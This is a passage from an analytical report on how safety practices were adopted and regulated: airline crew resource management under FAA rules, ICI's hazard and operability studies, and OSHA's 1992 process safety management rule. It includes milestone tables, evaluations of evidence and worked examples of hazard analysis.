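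The FAA first responded with a voluntary scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), which it adopted in October 1990. An airline that joined could design its own training instead of following the FAA's fixed syllabus. In return, it had to give all its crews CRM and LOFT, combine CRM with technical training, and send the FAA data showing that crews had mastered the skills. The FAA also issued advice for airlines outside the AQP, including an introductory handbook by Driskell and Adams.

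Eight of the ten major airlines joined AQP, but they moved their pilots into it slowly, one type of aircraft at a time. GAO reported that by September 1997 Delta was training 60% of its pilots under the programme, United 50% and Northwest 23%. The other five had not started. Some of these airlines were teaching CRM under the older rules, so the figures understate how many pilots had taken a CRM course. Still, an airline could volunteer for the more demanding version years before its pilots received it.

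Smaller airlines seemed less likely to join, and the FAA gave this as a reason for a mandate. Commuter flying was a particular concern. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report on commuter pilot training, had described several recent accidents in which investigators cited crew coordination and decision-making rather than flying ability. The FAA proposed a CRM requirement on 13 December 1994 and published the final rule on 20 December 1995. The rule covered all airlines, as well as commuter operators whose aircraft needed two pilots or had at least ten passenger seats.

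Pilots and flight engineers had to complete initial training in crew resource management by 19 March 1998, and flight attendants and dispatchers (who plan and follow flights from the ground) by 19 March 1999. Psychologists at the University of Texas, where Helmreich and colleagues worked, told the FAA that these deadlines allowed too much time. A group of flight attendants' unions wanted each deadline to be a year earlier. The FAA kept its dates because airlines had to train about 160,000 people, and earlier deadlines would have forced them to do so outside their normal training cycle. It also allowed airlines to count earlier courses toward the requirement.

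| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 1979 at the latest | NTSB calls breakdowns in cockpit teamwork a recurring problem |
| First working use | Late 1970s | KLM trains its pilots in human factors |
| First sharing outside the originating organisation | 1986 at the latest | Airlines report on their courses at a NASA workshop |
| Guidance | 1990 | FAA offers AQP, which includes CRM |
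| Mandate adopted | 20 December 1995 | FAA requires CRM at all airlines |
| Compliance date | 19 March 1998 | Pilots and flight engineers; a year later for flight attendants and dispatchers |

The 1990 date for CRM refers to a regulator's guidance, whereas TCAS had a consensus standard. An airline buying TCAS needed to know that its units would work with everyone else's. CRM courses did not have to match one another, and they changed a great deal.

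### From "charm school" to managing error

Helmreich and colleagues divide American CRM training into five generations. United's original programme followed the Managerial Grid, a course that two psychologists had developed for company managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles in an intensive seminar. Other airlines also borrowed from management training, and many courses used exercises unrelated to flying, such as the popular "Lost on the Moon", in which participants ranked the supplies they would need to survive.

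The courses aimed to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew members less timid. AHRQ's *Medical Teamwork and Patient Safety*, a review for the US government's health research agency, links these habits to the many airline pilots who came from the military, where they had learned not to question orders. Most pilots accepted the courses, but some denounced them as "charm school" or attempts to manipulate their personalities. The early courses were open to that criticism because they recommended general ways of dealing with people without defining how a pilot should behave in a cockpit.

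By the mid-1980s newer courses, such as Delta's, covered briefings, stress, decision-making and situational awareness. The "C" in CRM changed from "cockpit" to "crew". Pilots liked these courses better than the earlier ones, though some still complained of "psycho-babble". In the early 1990s airlines added material on cockpit automation and extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. The Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) then brought CRM into technical training, and several airlines added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists.

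Helmreich and colleagues thought that airlines had lost sight of CRM's purpose, which was to prevent errors. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better". They proposed a fifth generation of CRM based on the premise that everyone makes mistakes. Suppose that a pilot is about to enter the wrong position into the flight computer, which would steer the aircraft into a mountain. A careful briefing may prevent the mistake. If it doesn't, the other pilot may catch the wrong entry before the computer acts on it. If both pilots miss it, they may still notice that the aircraft is off course in time to turn away. Continental Airlines had adopted this approach by 1999, but Helmreich and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether it worked better.

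Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first CRM course and found that support for its basic ideas had slipped, even at airlines that provided recurrent training. They suspected that managers and examiners had failed to reinforce the training, and that courses designed to suit everyone from pilots to flight attendants had become too vague. Every airline also had a small group of pilots who rejected CRM outright, and remedial courses did little to change their minds.

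Courses that one American airline bought from another also had less effect than courses an airline developed for itself, and American courses did much worse abroad. Helmreich and colleagues explain the poor results abroad using the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared national cultures. In countries where people defer strongly to authority, such as China and much of Latin America, a first officer may think it disrespectful to challenge the captain, and training in assertiveness then achieves little. But some of these cultures also put the group before the individual, which may make teamwork easier to teach there than in the United States. The explanation is plausible, but Helmreich and colleagues give no figures for how much worse the exported courses did. Some airlines responded by adapting the training, and Malaysian Airlines made national culture part of its course.

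### Why the rule has no minimum hours

The FAA's 1994 proposal would have set minimum hours for CRM training, including eight for new flight attendants. Several airlines and trade associations objected. United told the FAA that "the notion of programmed hours is bankrupt", arguing that no training professional would judge a course by its length. The Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, wanted airlines to train people until they were proficient. The pilots' union wanted to keep the hours as a minimum, and one individual asked for 24 hours in a classroom and at least five in a simulator.

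The FAA agreed with the airlines and dropped the minimum. Inspectors would instead approve each course after considering its objectives, teaching methods, class sizes and ways of measuring results. The FAA also left the three components of a good course out of the rule, reasoning that airlines could meet the objectives in more than one way. The final text requires "approved" training, with almost no requirements for its content.

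This approach depended on inspectors being able to tell a good course from a bad one, but GAO found in 1997 that they often had little basis for judging. For airlines outside AQP, the FAA suggested topics such as "workload management" but did not explain how to build a course around them or how to judge whether pilots had learned anything. One inspector approved an airline's training because the airline had a good safety record and "would probably establish a good program". Another looked for signs that crew members were working together and catching errors. Inspectors also saw a conflict between CRM and the older training rules, under which each pilot was expected to perform without relying on anyone else.

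GAO thought AQP was much better, because airlines had to specify the CRM behaviour they expected in each phase of flight. It recommended that the FAA develop a similar process, with measurable criteria, for the older rules. The FAA agreed to improve its guidance but replied that researchers had not yet produced valid and reliable criteria for measuring CRM performance. That reply undermines its decision two years earlier to rely on results instead of requiring a minimum number of hours, which any inspector could have checked. A minimum would have ruled out a token course, though it would not have guaranteed good teaching. GAO eventually closed its recommendation as not implemented, after repeated delays to the FAA's planned rewrite of the training rules.

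### The long wait for charter flights

The 1995 rule left out most charter operators. NTSB's *Improve Crew Resource Management* records that the board had been asking for CRM training for charter crews of two or more pilots since 1980. The board put the issue on its "Most Wanted" list in 2006. The FAA proposed a rule in May 2009, issued the final version in January 2011 and set a compliance date of 22 March 2013, some 33 years after NTSB first asked.

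The FAA went further than the NTSB had requested by including flights with only one pilot. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2009) identified 24 charter accidents since 1997 that resulted directly from poor CRM and killed 83 people. Fourteen of the 24 involved a lone pilot. In one, a sightseeing pilot in Hawaii without a current weather briefing flew into cloud and hit the side of Mauna Loa, killing all ten people on board. Even without a crew, a pilot can consult forecasters and controllers and has to decide when to turn back.

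Cost does not explain the delay. In *Crew Resource Management Training for Crewmembers in Part 135 Operations* (2011), the FAA estimated that the rule would cost the charter industry about $12.7 million over ten years. It valued each death prevented at $6 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented two deaths and one serious injury. Yet by the FAA's estimates, 30 years after United's first course, only about 4% of operators taught CRM voluntarily: all 26 of the largest, 40 of the 400 medium-sized ones and none of the 1,199 small ones.

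The charter rule lists eight subjects that a course must cover, including fatigue, workload and the captain's authority, but again sets no minimum hours. In its cost estimate, the FAA assumed initial training for pilots would take three or four hours. The Northwest pilots had received about that much before their crash in 1987. Charter operators are mostly small and their flights are often simpler, so a shorter course may be enough for some of them. Even so, the training the FAA expected under the rule was much shorter than the 12-hour courses it had praised in 1995.

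### Does the training work?

Researchers often judge training by whether people like it, learn from it and behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the result it wanted. The evidence for CRM is weaker on the last of these. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer.

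An update, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), added 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Participants still liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety remained unknown. In *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues combined 16 studies statistically. Participants rated the training 4 out of 5 on average, and it had large effects on some measures of attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

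The most useful evidence on behaviour probably comes from line audits, in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and rate the crew, without penalties for poor performance. Helmreich and colleagues prefer these to simulator tests because a crew can cooperate well in a test and stop the next day. Their audits showed that crews behaved more as intended after CRM training that included LOFT and recurrent sessions. Audits also showed that many pilots ignored some of the advice, such as to fly manually rather than reprogram the computer when they were busy. Crews may behave better when someone is watching. Helmreich's group also helped develop both the training and the methods of evaluating it, so independent audits would be more convincing.

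Researchers measured attitudes by giving pilots questionnaires before and after training. The questions covered beliefs that had played a part in accidents, such as how far junior crew members should speak up. Attitudes improved at a number of airlines, although some of the improvement had faded by the later surveys. Pilots who reject CRM in a questionnaire are unlikely to practise it, but pilots may also learn the approved answers without practising it.

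Airline accidents are too rare to provide a good test of CRM, and those that good teamwork prevents usually leave no record. From 1984 to 1993, the FAA counted 17 airline accidents in which poor crew coordination was a probable cause, or about one in every 3.6 million flights. If such accidents happen independently, chance alone will typically move a ten-year total of 17 up or down by about four, the square root of 17. A course that prevented a quarter of the accidents would also lower the total by about four, so even ten years of data would not reliably reveal a benefit of that size. Any change would also be hard to attribute to CRM, because airlines introduced it at different times and in different forms, and in the early 1990s they were also fitting TCAS and windshear warnings.

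GAO instead looked for failures of CRM in 169 accidents at the major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of the accidents, and in nearly a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not used CRM correctly. In a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order to push the nose down and the first officer did not question it. Cases like this show that the problem was still serious after more than a decade of CRM, but not how much training reduces it, because GAO did not compare trained crews with untrained ones.

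For its 2011 charter rule, the FAA made a before-and-after comparison of airline accidents with causes relevant to CRM, using the rates for 1988–97 and the following ten years. The rate fell by about 12% for all such accidents and by 25% for fatal ones. Neither change was statistically significant, and the FAA used the figures only as an upper limit on what CRM might achieve for charter operators.

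Those percentages cast doubt on whether the airline rule was worth its cost. In 1995, the FAA estimated that training airline crews would cost $230 million over ten years and would be worth $305 million if it prevented every accident caused by poor coordination. The training had to prevent over 75% of those accidents to cover its cost. If it prevented 25%, the benefit would be about $76 million, or about a third of the cost. But the comparison may well understate the effect of CRM, because many of the pilots flying before 1998 had already taken a course.

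## How did hazard and operability studies spread beyond one company?

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. One of its engineers published the method in 1974, and an international standard followed in 2001. Like CRM, HAZOP could spread without a mandate. American federal law has never required it by name, although the 1992 process safety rule lists it as one of several accepted methods.

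### How a study works

A HAZOP team looks for deviations by working through a detailed drawing of the plant. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*. The team has an experienced leader and includes designers and users of the plant. They divide the drawing into nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and state what each node should do. They then combine a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Each combination that makes sense is a deviation for the team to investigate.

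ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, from February 1977, reduces the investigation to four questions: could there be more flow than normal, what could cause it, what would the consequences be, and how could the company prevent them? ICI preferred these questions to a checklist because people using a checklist miss any hazard that isn't on it. If they keep adding items to fill the gaps, the list becomes so long that nobody wants to use it.

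Suppose a pump sends a liquid from a storage tank through a control valve into a reactor. The liquid reacts on arrival and gives off heat, which cooling water removes. The intended flow is 10 cubic metres an hour. Part of the team's record for this node might look like this.

| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The pump stops | The reactor cools; after a restart, liquid may collect unreacted and then react all at once | Require operators to reheat the reactor before restarting the pump |
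| Less | Dirt partly blocks the pipe | Output falls | Fit a low-flow alarm |
| More | The control valve sticks open | The reactor overheats and may burst | Fit a separate valve that closes automatically at high temperature |
| Reverse | The pump stops and the non-return valve fails | The reactor's contents flow back into the tank | Add a second non-return valve of a different type |
| As well as | Water gets into the tank | An unwanted reaction starts | Test each delivery for water |

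For "more flow", suppose the cooling water can remove the heat produced by 12 cubic metres an hour, but the valve lets through 18 when fully open. A third of the heat then stays in the reactor, and the temperature keeps rising. The team first judges how bad this could be while ignoring any alarms and shut-off systems already in the design, then considers whether those safeguards are good enough.

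The "reverse" row resembles an accident described in ICI's newsletter. A non-return valve, which should let fluid through in only one direction, failed when a pump stopped. High-pressure gas flowed back and spun the pump and its motor backwards so fast that the motor was damaged beyond repair. The newsletter suggested considering two valves in a row, preferably of different types so that one kind of fault would not disable both.

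The team gives each action to a named person, who reports back later. It should not try to redesign the plant during the meeting. Some leaders also have the team rate the severity of each consequence. Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* uses a scale from 0 to 4, on which an event of severity S should happen less than once in 10<sup>S</sup> years. For an event rated 4, that is less than once in 10,000 years.

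### Two starting dates

HAZOP grew out of critical examination, a technique ICI used in the 1960s to question management decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months, or about 150 person-days. They found many hazards and operating problems that the designers had not foreseen.

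Trevor Kletz, who later became ICI's best-known safety adviser, called this the first recognisable HAZOP. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* quotes him as saying that he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest in the new one, although people sometimes credit him with inventing the method.

The phenol study is often dated to 1963, but Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates it to 1964. Crawley also writes that ICI first tried the fully developed method in 1968, on a boiler plant, in a study led by Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell. The two accounts are compatible if the phenol team did an early version of a HAZOP and the boiler team did a complete one. Counting from the boiler study instead of the phenol study shortens any later adoption lag by four or five years. Mocellin and colleagues place the origin in the 1970s, which fits the method's publication but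 not its invention.

ICI had financial as well as safety reasons for doing hazard and operability studies. It was building much larger plants than before, and some of them worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. Finding such faults on a drawing could save the company a lot of money, whether or not its competitors did the same.

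### Why it took ten years to leave ICI

Secrecy was probably not the main reason hazard and operability studies took time to spread beyond ICI. Two engineers from another ICI division, Elliott and Owen, had already presented the underlying questioning technique to a branch of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the British professional body for chemical engineers.

ICI probably had no finished method to publish until 1968 and few people whose job was to promote one. The company had left safety to elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects, who concentrated on trips and falls. After fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967, it appointed Kletz as a technical safety adviser in 1968. Other ICI engineers, notably Lawley, Knowlton and Shipley, spent the following years developing HAZOP by using it.

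Kletz was keen to share what ICI learned. He sent his first safety newsletter to about 30 colleagues in 1968, and by the time he retired in 1982 the newsletter went to several thousand people, including staff at other companies and government inspectors. He also helped set up a group in which companies exchanged safety information, according to SHP's *Professor Trevor Kletz safety pioneer*.

In *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, Kletz gave four reasons why ICI let him publicise its accidents. He thought anyone who could help prevent accidents had a moral duty to do so. Other companies sent useful reports in return. The public judged the chemical industry as a whole, so an accident at one company damaged the rest. ICI also spent heavily on safety, and telling competitors about its work encouraged them to spend as much. These reasons also apply to sharing HAZOP, and the last suggests that a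 company with high safety costs can gain commercially by giving its methods away.

### Flixborough and the first publications

Lawley's paper on the method appeared in the magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress* in April 1974. On 1 June, an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant near Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, killed 28 people. After a vessel cracked, the company had bypassed it with a temporary pipe whose design no qualified mechanical engineer had checked. A large cloud of flammable vapour escaped and exploded.

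Mocellin and colleagues think a proper review of the change would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. A HAZOP of the original plant would not have been enough, because the temporary pipe was not on the original drawings, so the company would have had to do another study before installing it. Kletz thought the most important lesson was to keep smaller amounts of flammable material on site. The plant held several hundred tonnes of it, partly because only 6% of the raw material reacted on each pass through the plant.

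IChemE organised the first HAZOP course outside ICI later in 1974. ICI supplied the tutors, and every place was taken. The explosion probably helped fill the course, but it cannot have prompted Lawley's paper, which was already in print.

Knowlton and Shipley wrote an ICI report in February 1976 that dealt particularly with small plants and with batch plants, which make a product in separate lots. According to Lihou, the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, based its 1977 guide on this report. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists another guide, which Knowlton wrote for the firm Chemetics International in 1981. In 1983, Kletz published a book on HAZOP and on hazard analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how serious they will be. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, published its HAZOP guide, IEC 61882,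 in 2001 and replaced it in 2016, according to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017).

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 1964 at the latest | ICI looks for hidden faults in the design of its phenol plant |
| First working use | 1963–64 or 1968 | Phenol study, or first trial of the full method |
| First sharing outside the originating organisation | April 1974 | Lawley's paper |
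| Industry guidance | 1977 | Chemical Industries Association guide |
| Consensus standard | 2001 | IEC 61882 |
| Mandate adopted | None for HAZOP itself | The American rule of 1992 accepts it as one option |
| Compliance date | None for HAZOP itself | |

The trade association's guide came only three years after Lawley's paper, but the international standard took another 24 years. The standard's date is a poor indicator of when HAZOP became normal practice, because Pitt (1994), in *Hazard and Operability Studies*, already considered such studies well established in chemical and nuclear engineering. Pitt also proposed using them to find financial hazards in business procedures.

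American companies can still choose another method. Contra Costa Health's *Process Hazard Analysis/Action Items* (2024), guidance from a Californian county, lists HAZOP alongside checklists, "what-if" sessions and failure mode analysis, which examines how individual components can fail. It suggests that another method may be better for simple installations, such as storage tanks.

### The people who carried it

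The spread of HAZOP also depended on people who had done it, because a study leader has to learn when to press a question and when to move on, which is hard to pick up from a paper. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history of ICI's safety work in Australia, shows how such people spread the method there.

The first Australian studies took place in 1976 at an ICI plant near Sydney that made an ingredient for livestock medicines. The engineers used written guidance that Kletz had sent around the company. Kletz visited in 1977 to train Mark Tweeddale, who then promoted HAZOP on larger projects. One was a $36 million plastics plant with more than 100 drawings to examine. The engineers who worked on it learned to lead studies of their own.

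Contractors learned the method from ICI. When ICI hired the American firm C F Braun to design a polypropylene plant in 1977, Braun's staff took part in a study that lasted about a year. In 1980 ICI hired the German firm Linde to design and build another plant. The contract required HAZOP studies, although no law did, and Linde's engineers in Munich did them alongside ICI's.

In the 1980s, ICI's Australian safety group began selling hazard studies and other advice to outside clients, and it worked as far away as Malaysia and Taiwan. It added courses for HAZOP participants and leaders around 1990, and former employees were still teaching them in 2017.

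Staff who left ICI took their knowledge with them. Tweeddale became a professor at the University of Sydney in 1989, and Kletz moved to Loughborough University. A chemist who joined the drug company Smith Kline and French in 1979 recalled in C&I that he introduced ICI's principles of hazard testing there. His speciality was runaway chemical reactions rather than HAZOP, but former staff probably spread other ICI methods the same way.

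Each new industry had to adapt the method. Offshore oil companies adopted it in the late 1970s, but the original version suited plants that run steadily. Drilling involves many separate operations, so study leaders added prompts for particular tasks and equipment. Water companies were also using HAZOP by the time of Lihou's paper, and their teams looked for ways that bacteria or too much chlorine could reach customers.

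### What a study finds and misses

The best evidence that HAZOP finds real problems comes from individual cases. Lihou describes a study of an offshore platform where a pipe had two valves, but the operating instructions mentioned only one. The team realised that operators would probably leave the other valve open, so anyone who accidentally opened the valve in the instructions could release hot oil. Lihou also reports on eight studies in the chemical, offshore and water industries. All the potentially catastrophic events the teams identified involved the escape of dangerous material, often because a valve stuck or someone had to operate one by hand.

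In Crawley's example from the Clyde oil platform in 1984, the team found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that removes gas from drilling fluid, so the designers made the seal deeper. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had a standard degasser, gas later blew through a similar seal and reached the drilling area. Crawley thinks the deeper seal and another change made on Clyde could have reduced the damage. That is plausible, but Crawley worked on the Clyde design, and one success doesn't show how often teams find such faults.

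The Australian history describes an American company that bought the same polypropylene design as ICI at the same time but decided not to do a HAZOP. ICI's plant started without process problems, and its first product met the specification. The American plant started 18 months late and had great difficulty making acceptable product. This supports the claim that HAZOP saves money, but the companies may also have differed in experience or management, and the story comes from a history of ICI's own achievements.

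Flavell-While reports that ICI's fatal accident rate fell from 7 deaths per 100 million working hours (roughly the combined working lives of 1,000 people) in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982. The rate for process hazards, such as fires and explosions, fell from 4 to almost none, while the rate for other causes fell only from 3 to about 2.5. Most of the improvement was in the kind of accident that HAZOP is meant to prevent. But ICI was also analysing risks numerically, redesigning processes and circulating Kletz's accident reports, so these figures don't isolate HAZOP's contribution.

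Teams also miss problems. In one case that Crawley describes, a drain had a spring-loaded valve to keep air out, but the spring was so strong that oil could not get out either. The team missed this because the symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve. In another plant, steam equipment failed when a pipe froze on a very cold and windy night. Crawley estimates that a HAZOP would have had about a 50% chance of predicting this.

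Crawley suggests that a team often has two chances to find a problem, because different guide words can lead to the same fault. A team that misses a fault 20% of the time on each attempt would then miss it both times only 4% of the time. This is too optimistic when both attempts fail for the same reason, such as a drawing that omits the type of valve.

Other weaknesses come from studying the plant one node at a time. Mocellin and colleagues note that a small deviation in one node can cause serious trouble in another, and that several failures at once are hard to analyse. They also warn that the orderly procedure can give a team false confidence that it has covered everything. Nobody can directly check whether it has, because there is no complete list of a plant's hazards to compare with the team's record.

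### The cost and the paper exercise

HAZOP takes a lot of skilled people's time. The 1976 study near Sydney ran for two days a week over nine months, or about 300 person-days for a core team of four. The project being studied cost at most a tenth as much as the $36 million plastics plant. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that the work is so tiring that teams should meet for only half a day at a time, and that companies tend to repeat the study every five years.

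Researchers have long tried to automate some of this work. Pasman and Rogers describe one system that reportedly halved the time a study took, and another for which people judged only 10–30% of the scenarios it produced to be correct and useful. Taylor concluded in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that automated methods dating back to the 1970s had still not displaced expensive manual studies.

Companies under pressure to save time can hold HAZOP meetings without much thought. Crawley, who helped write IChemE's guide to good HAZOP practice, says many leaders in the 1980s had only a few days' experience. They read out every combination of guide word and parameter, even the meaningless ones, while a secretary who might not understand the technology took notes. A better leader would ask what happens if a particular pump stops, and notice when someone frowned at a colleague's answer. IChemE published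 its guide in 2000, partly to make studies more consistent, and training courses for leaders and team members followed.

The guide did not ensure that companies acted on the results. In the 1980s some people thought that once the team had met, nobody needed to finish the record or show that the actions had been completed. In 2018 Crawley still saw signs that companies treated HAZOP as a "necessary evil" and overlooked the actions afterwards. Pasman and Rogers found that even finished studies were little used in daily work, because operators usually knew little about the results for their own plant and sometimes had no access to them.

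## How did process safety management become law?

In February 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, made hazard analysis compulsory at plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Its process safety management (PSM) rule also required the follow-up that companies often neglected after a HAZOP: acting on the team's findings, recording what they did and telling the workers affected. The rule came a little over seven years after the Bhopal disaster in India. Companies had until May 1997 to analyse the last of their existing processes.

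### Fourteen linked duties

OSHA's *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) covers any process that contains a threshold amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. With some exceptions, it also covers processes that contain 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. An employer with a covered process has 14 duties.

| Duty | What the employer must do |
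|---|---|
| Employee participation | Consult workers and their representatives, and let them see the hazard analyses |
| Process safety information | Compile data on the chemicals, technology and equipment, including safe limits for temperature and pressure |
| Process hazard analysis | Have a team look for what could go wrong, and update its work at least every five years |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for every phase from start-up to emergency shutdown, and certify each year that they are current |
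| Training | Train operators before they start and at least every three years afterwards |
| Contractors | Check contractors' safety records and tell them about the hazards |
| Pre-startup review | Confirm that a new or significantly modified plant is ready before chemicals enter it |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair vessels, pipes, valves, pumps and alarms |
| Hot work permits | Issue a permit for welding and similar work near the process |
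| Management of change | Assess and authorise any change other than a like-for-like replacement |
| Incident investigation | Start investigating within 48 hours any event that caused, or could have caused, a catastrophic release |
| Emergency planning | Prepare a plan for the whole plant |
| Compliance audits | Check compliance at least every three years and document corrections |
| Trade secrets | Give the people doing this work the information they need, even if it is confidential |

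A change to the reactor in the earlier HAZOP example shows how these duties work together. The reactor's cooling can handle 12 cubic metres of liquid an hour, but its control valve lets through up to 18. Suppose the company plans to increase output by fitting a valve that lets through 24.

If the new valve met the original design specification, it would be a "replacement in kind" and the company could simply install it. The larger valve doesn't meet the specification, so the company must follow its written procedure for managing change. Before work begins, the company must set out the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will take and who must approve it.

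The engineers return to the hazard analysis to judge the effect on safety. If the old valve stuck open, the reactor would receive 6 cubic metres an hour more than the cooling could handle. With the new valve the excess is 12, so the reactor would heat up about twice as fast. If operators had ten minutes in the earlier study between the high-temperature alarm and when the vessel might burst, they now have about five. The company may need an automatic shut-off valve that closes sooner.

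Contractors who weld in a new valve need a hot work permit, and the company must tell them about nearby fire and toxic hazards. The company also checks that the valve suits the process, adds it to the inspection schedule, and updates the drawings, safe limits and operating instructions. Operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose jobs the change affects must be trained before the plant restarts. A pre-startup review confirms that all these steps are complete.

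Missing one step can make the others ineffective. For example, if nobody updates the instructions, an operator will still expect to have ten minutes after the alarm. OSHA considered management of change one of the most important parts of the rule, because many of the accidents it had reviewed followed a change to a process. It cited Flixborough as an example, where the company had installed a temporary pipe.

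The rule doesn't specify how fast the shut-off valve must close or what probability of an explosion is acceptable. Mobil told OSHA that numerical risk assessments depended on subjective judgements and that the country had no accepted risk limits for industrial processes. OSHA agreed to require only a qualitative evaluation of what might happen if the safeguards failed.

### Europe acts first

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The European Economic Community adopted the Seveso Directive in 1982 in response to this accident and the one at Flixborough. The directive required operators to identify their major hazards and show the authorities that they had taken suitable precautions. Britain introduced its own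 regulations in 1984.

The directive took six years from the Seveso release, and the American rule took seven from Bhopal. Europe regulated first, but its 1982 directive did not require a safety management system of the American kind. Europe added an explicit requirement in a replacement directive in 1996, four years after the PSM rule.

### From Bhopal to a federal rule

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. OSHA put the deaths at more than 2,000, and later estimates are much higher. The agency investigated American producers and users of the same chemical and found that its own standards covered everyday exposure to chemicals and the design of some equipment, but not the prevention of very large releases. Inspectors could rely only on the employer's general duty to keep a workplace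 free of recognised hazards, and they needed industry standards to support their case.

A chemical release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985. OSHA responded with special inspections of a small part of the chemical industry. It concluded in its report that detailed equipment rules tended to "freeze technology" and might even reduce employers' efforts. It recommended performance-based standards for how companies managed production as a whole, and this approach became the central idea of process safety management.

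Industry groups were also working to prevent major accidents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 to develop and publish guidance. The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote a report on process safety management for its members. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, drafted recommended practices and urged OSHA to regulate safety management instead of specifying equipment.

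Some states passed laws on preventing chemical accidents before the federal government did. New Jersey and California passed theirs in 1986, and Delaware followed in 1988. Congress also passed a law in 1986, but it mainly helped states and towns plan for chemical emergencies.

On 23 October 1989 a Phillips 66 plastics plant exploded in Pasadena, Texas. OSHA counted 24 deaths, though most later accounts give 23. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards*. On 5 July an explosion at an Arco Chemical plant near Houston killed 17 people. OSHA published its own proposal on 17 July, in *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Covering Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1990).

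Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* traced OSHA's effort to the Phillips accident. That explosion probably hastened the proposal, but OSHA had been inspecting chemical companies' management systems since the mid-1980s. The Arco explosion came too late to have much influence on the text.

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990, Congress ordered OSHA to issue a chemical process safety standard within a year and listed 14 things the standard had to require of employers. Nearly all were already in the proposal OSHA had published four months earlier. The main addition was a duty to consult workers and their representatives.

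OSHA signed the final rule on 14 February 1992, three months after the deadline. Most of its requirements were to take effect on 26 May, but OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* records a stay of the effective date for those on operating procedures, contractors, mechanical integrity and management of change.

Companies had longer to finish their hazard analyses. A quarter were due by May 1994, half by May 1995, three quarters by May 1996 and the rest by May 1997. An analysis completed after May 1987 counted if it met the new requirements. API had asked for seven years because it thought there were too few experienced people to lead the analyses. OSHA allowed five, partly because oil and chemical companies had already started this work under their own associations' programmes.

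The 1990 amendments gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the parallel task of protecting people and the environment outside the plant. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, EPA adopted its list of chemicals in 1994 and issued its accident prevention rules in 1996. For its strictest category of plants, EPA adopted most of OSHA's requirements with minor changes. Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information* quotes EPA's explanation that one prevention programme should satisfy both agencies.

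| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | 1985 at the latest | OSHA finds that its standards do not cover large releases |
| First working use | No single date | Companies combine older practices gradually |
| First sharing outside the originating organisation | 1985 | Engineers found the Center for Chemical Process Safety |
| Industry guidance | January 1990 at the latest | API publishes Recommended Practice 750 |
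| Mandate adopted | February 1992 | OSHA issues the PSM rule; New Jersey and California had laws from 1986 |
| Compliance date | 26 May 1992 to 26 May 1997 | Most duties first, the last hazard analyses five years later |

The second row has a blank because it is hard to date the start of a management system. TCAS first worked on a particular aircraft in a particular month, but a chemical company might have had written procedures for decades, started HAZOP in the 1970s and added change control after an accident, with no single day on which it began "process safety management".

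### What OSHA took from industry and the states

OSHA wrote in 1992 that no consensus standard for process safety management existed, but it had other material to work from. Its list of toxic and reactive chemicals drew on the New Jersey and Delaware laws, the Seveso Directive, British guidance, API's practice, and lists from the World Bank, EPA, the National Fire Protection Association and Organization Resources Counselors. Every chemical it chose was in at least one of these sources.

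OSHA set the thresholds using a method similar to Delaware's. For an explosive chemical, it calculated how much would produce a blast pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away. For a toxic one, it modelled how the gas would drift downwind over an hour, assuming average weather and no barriers.

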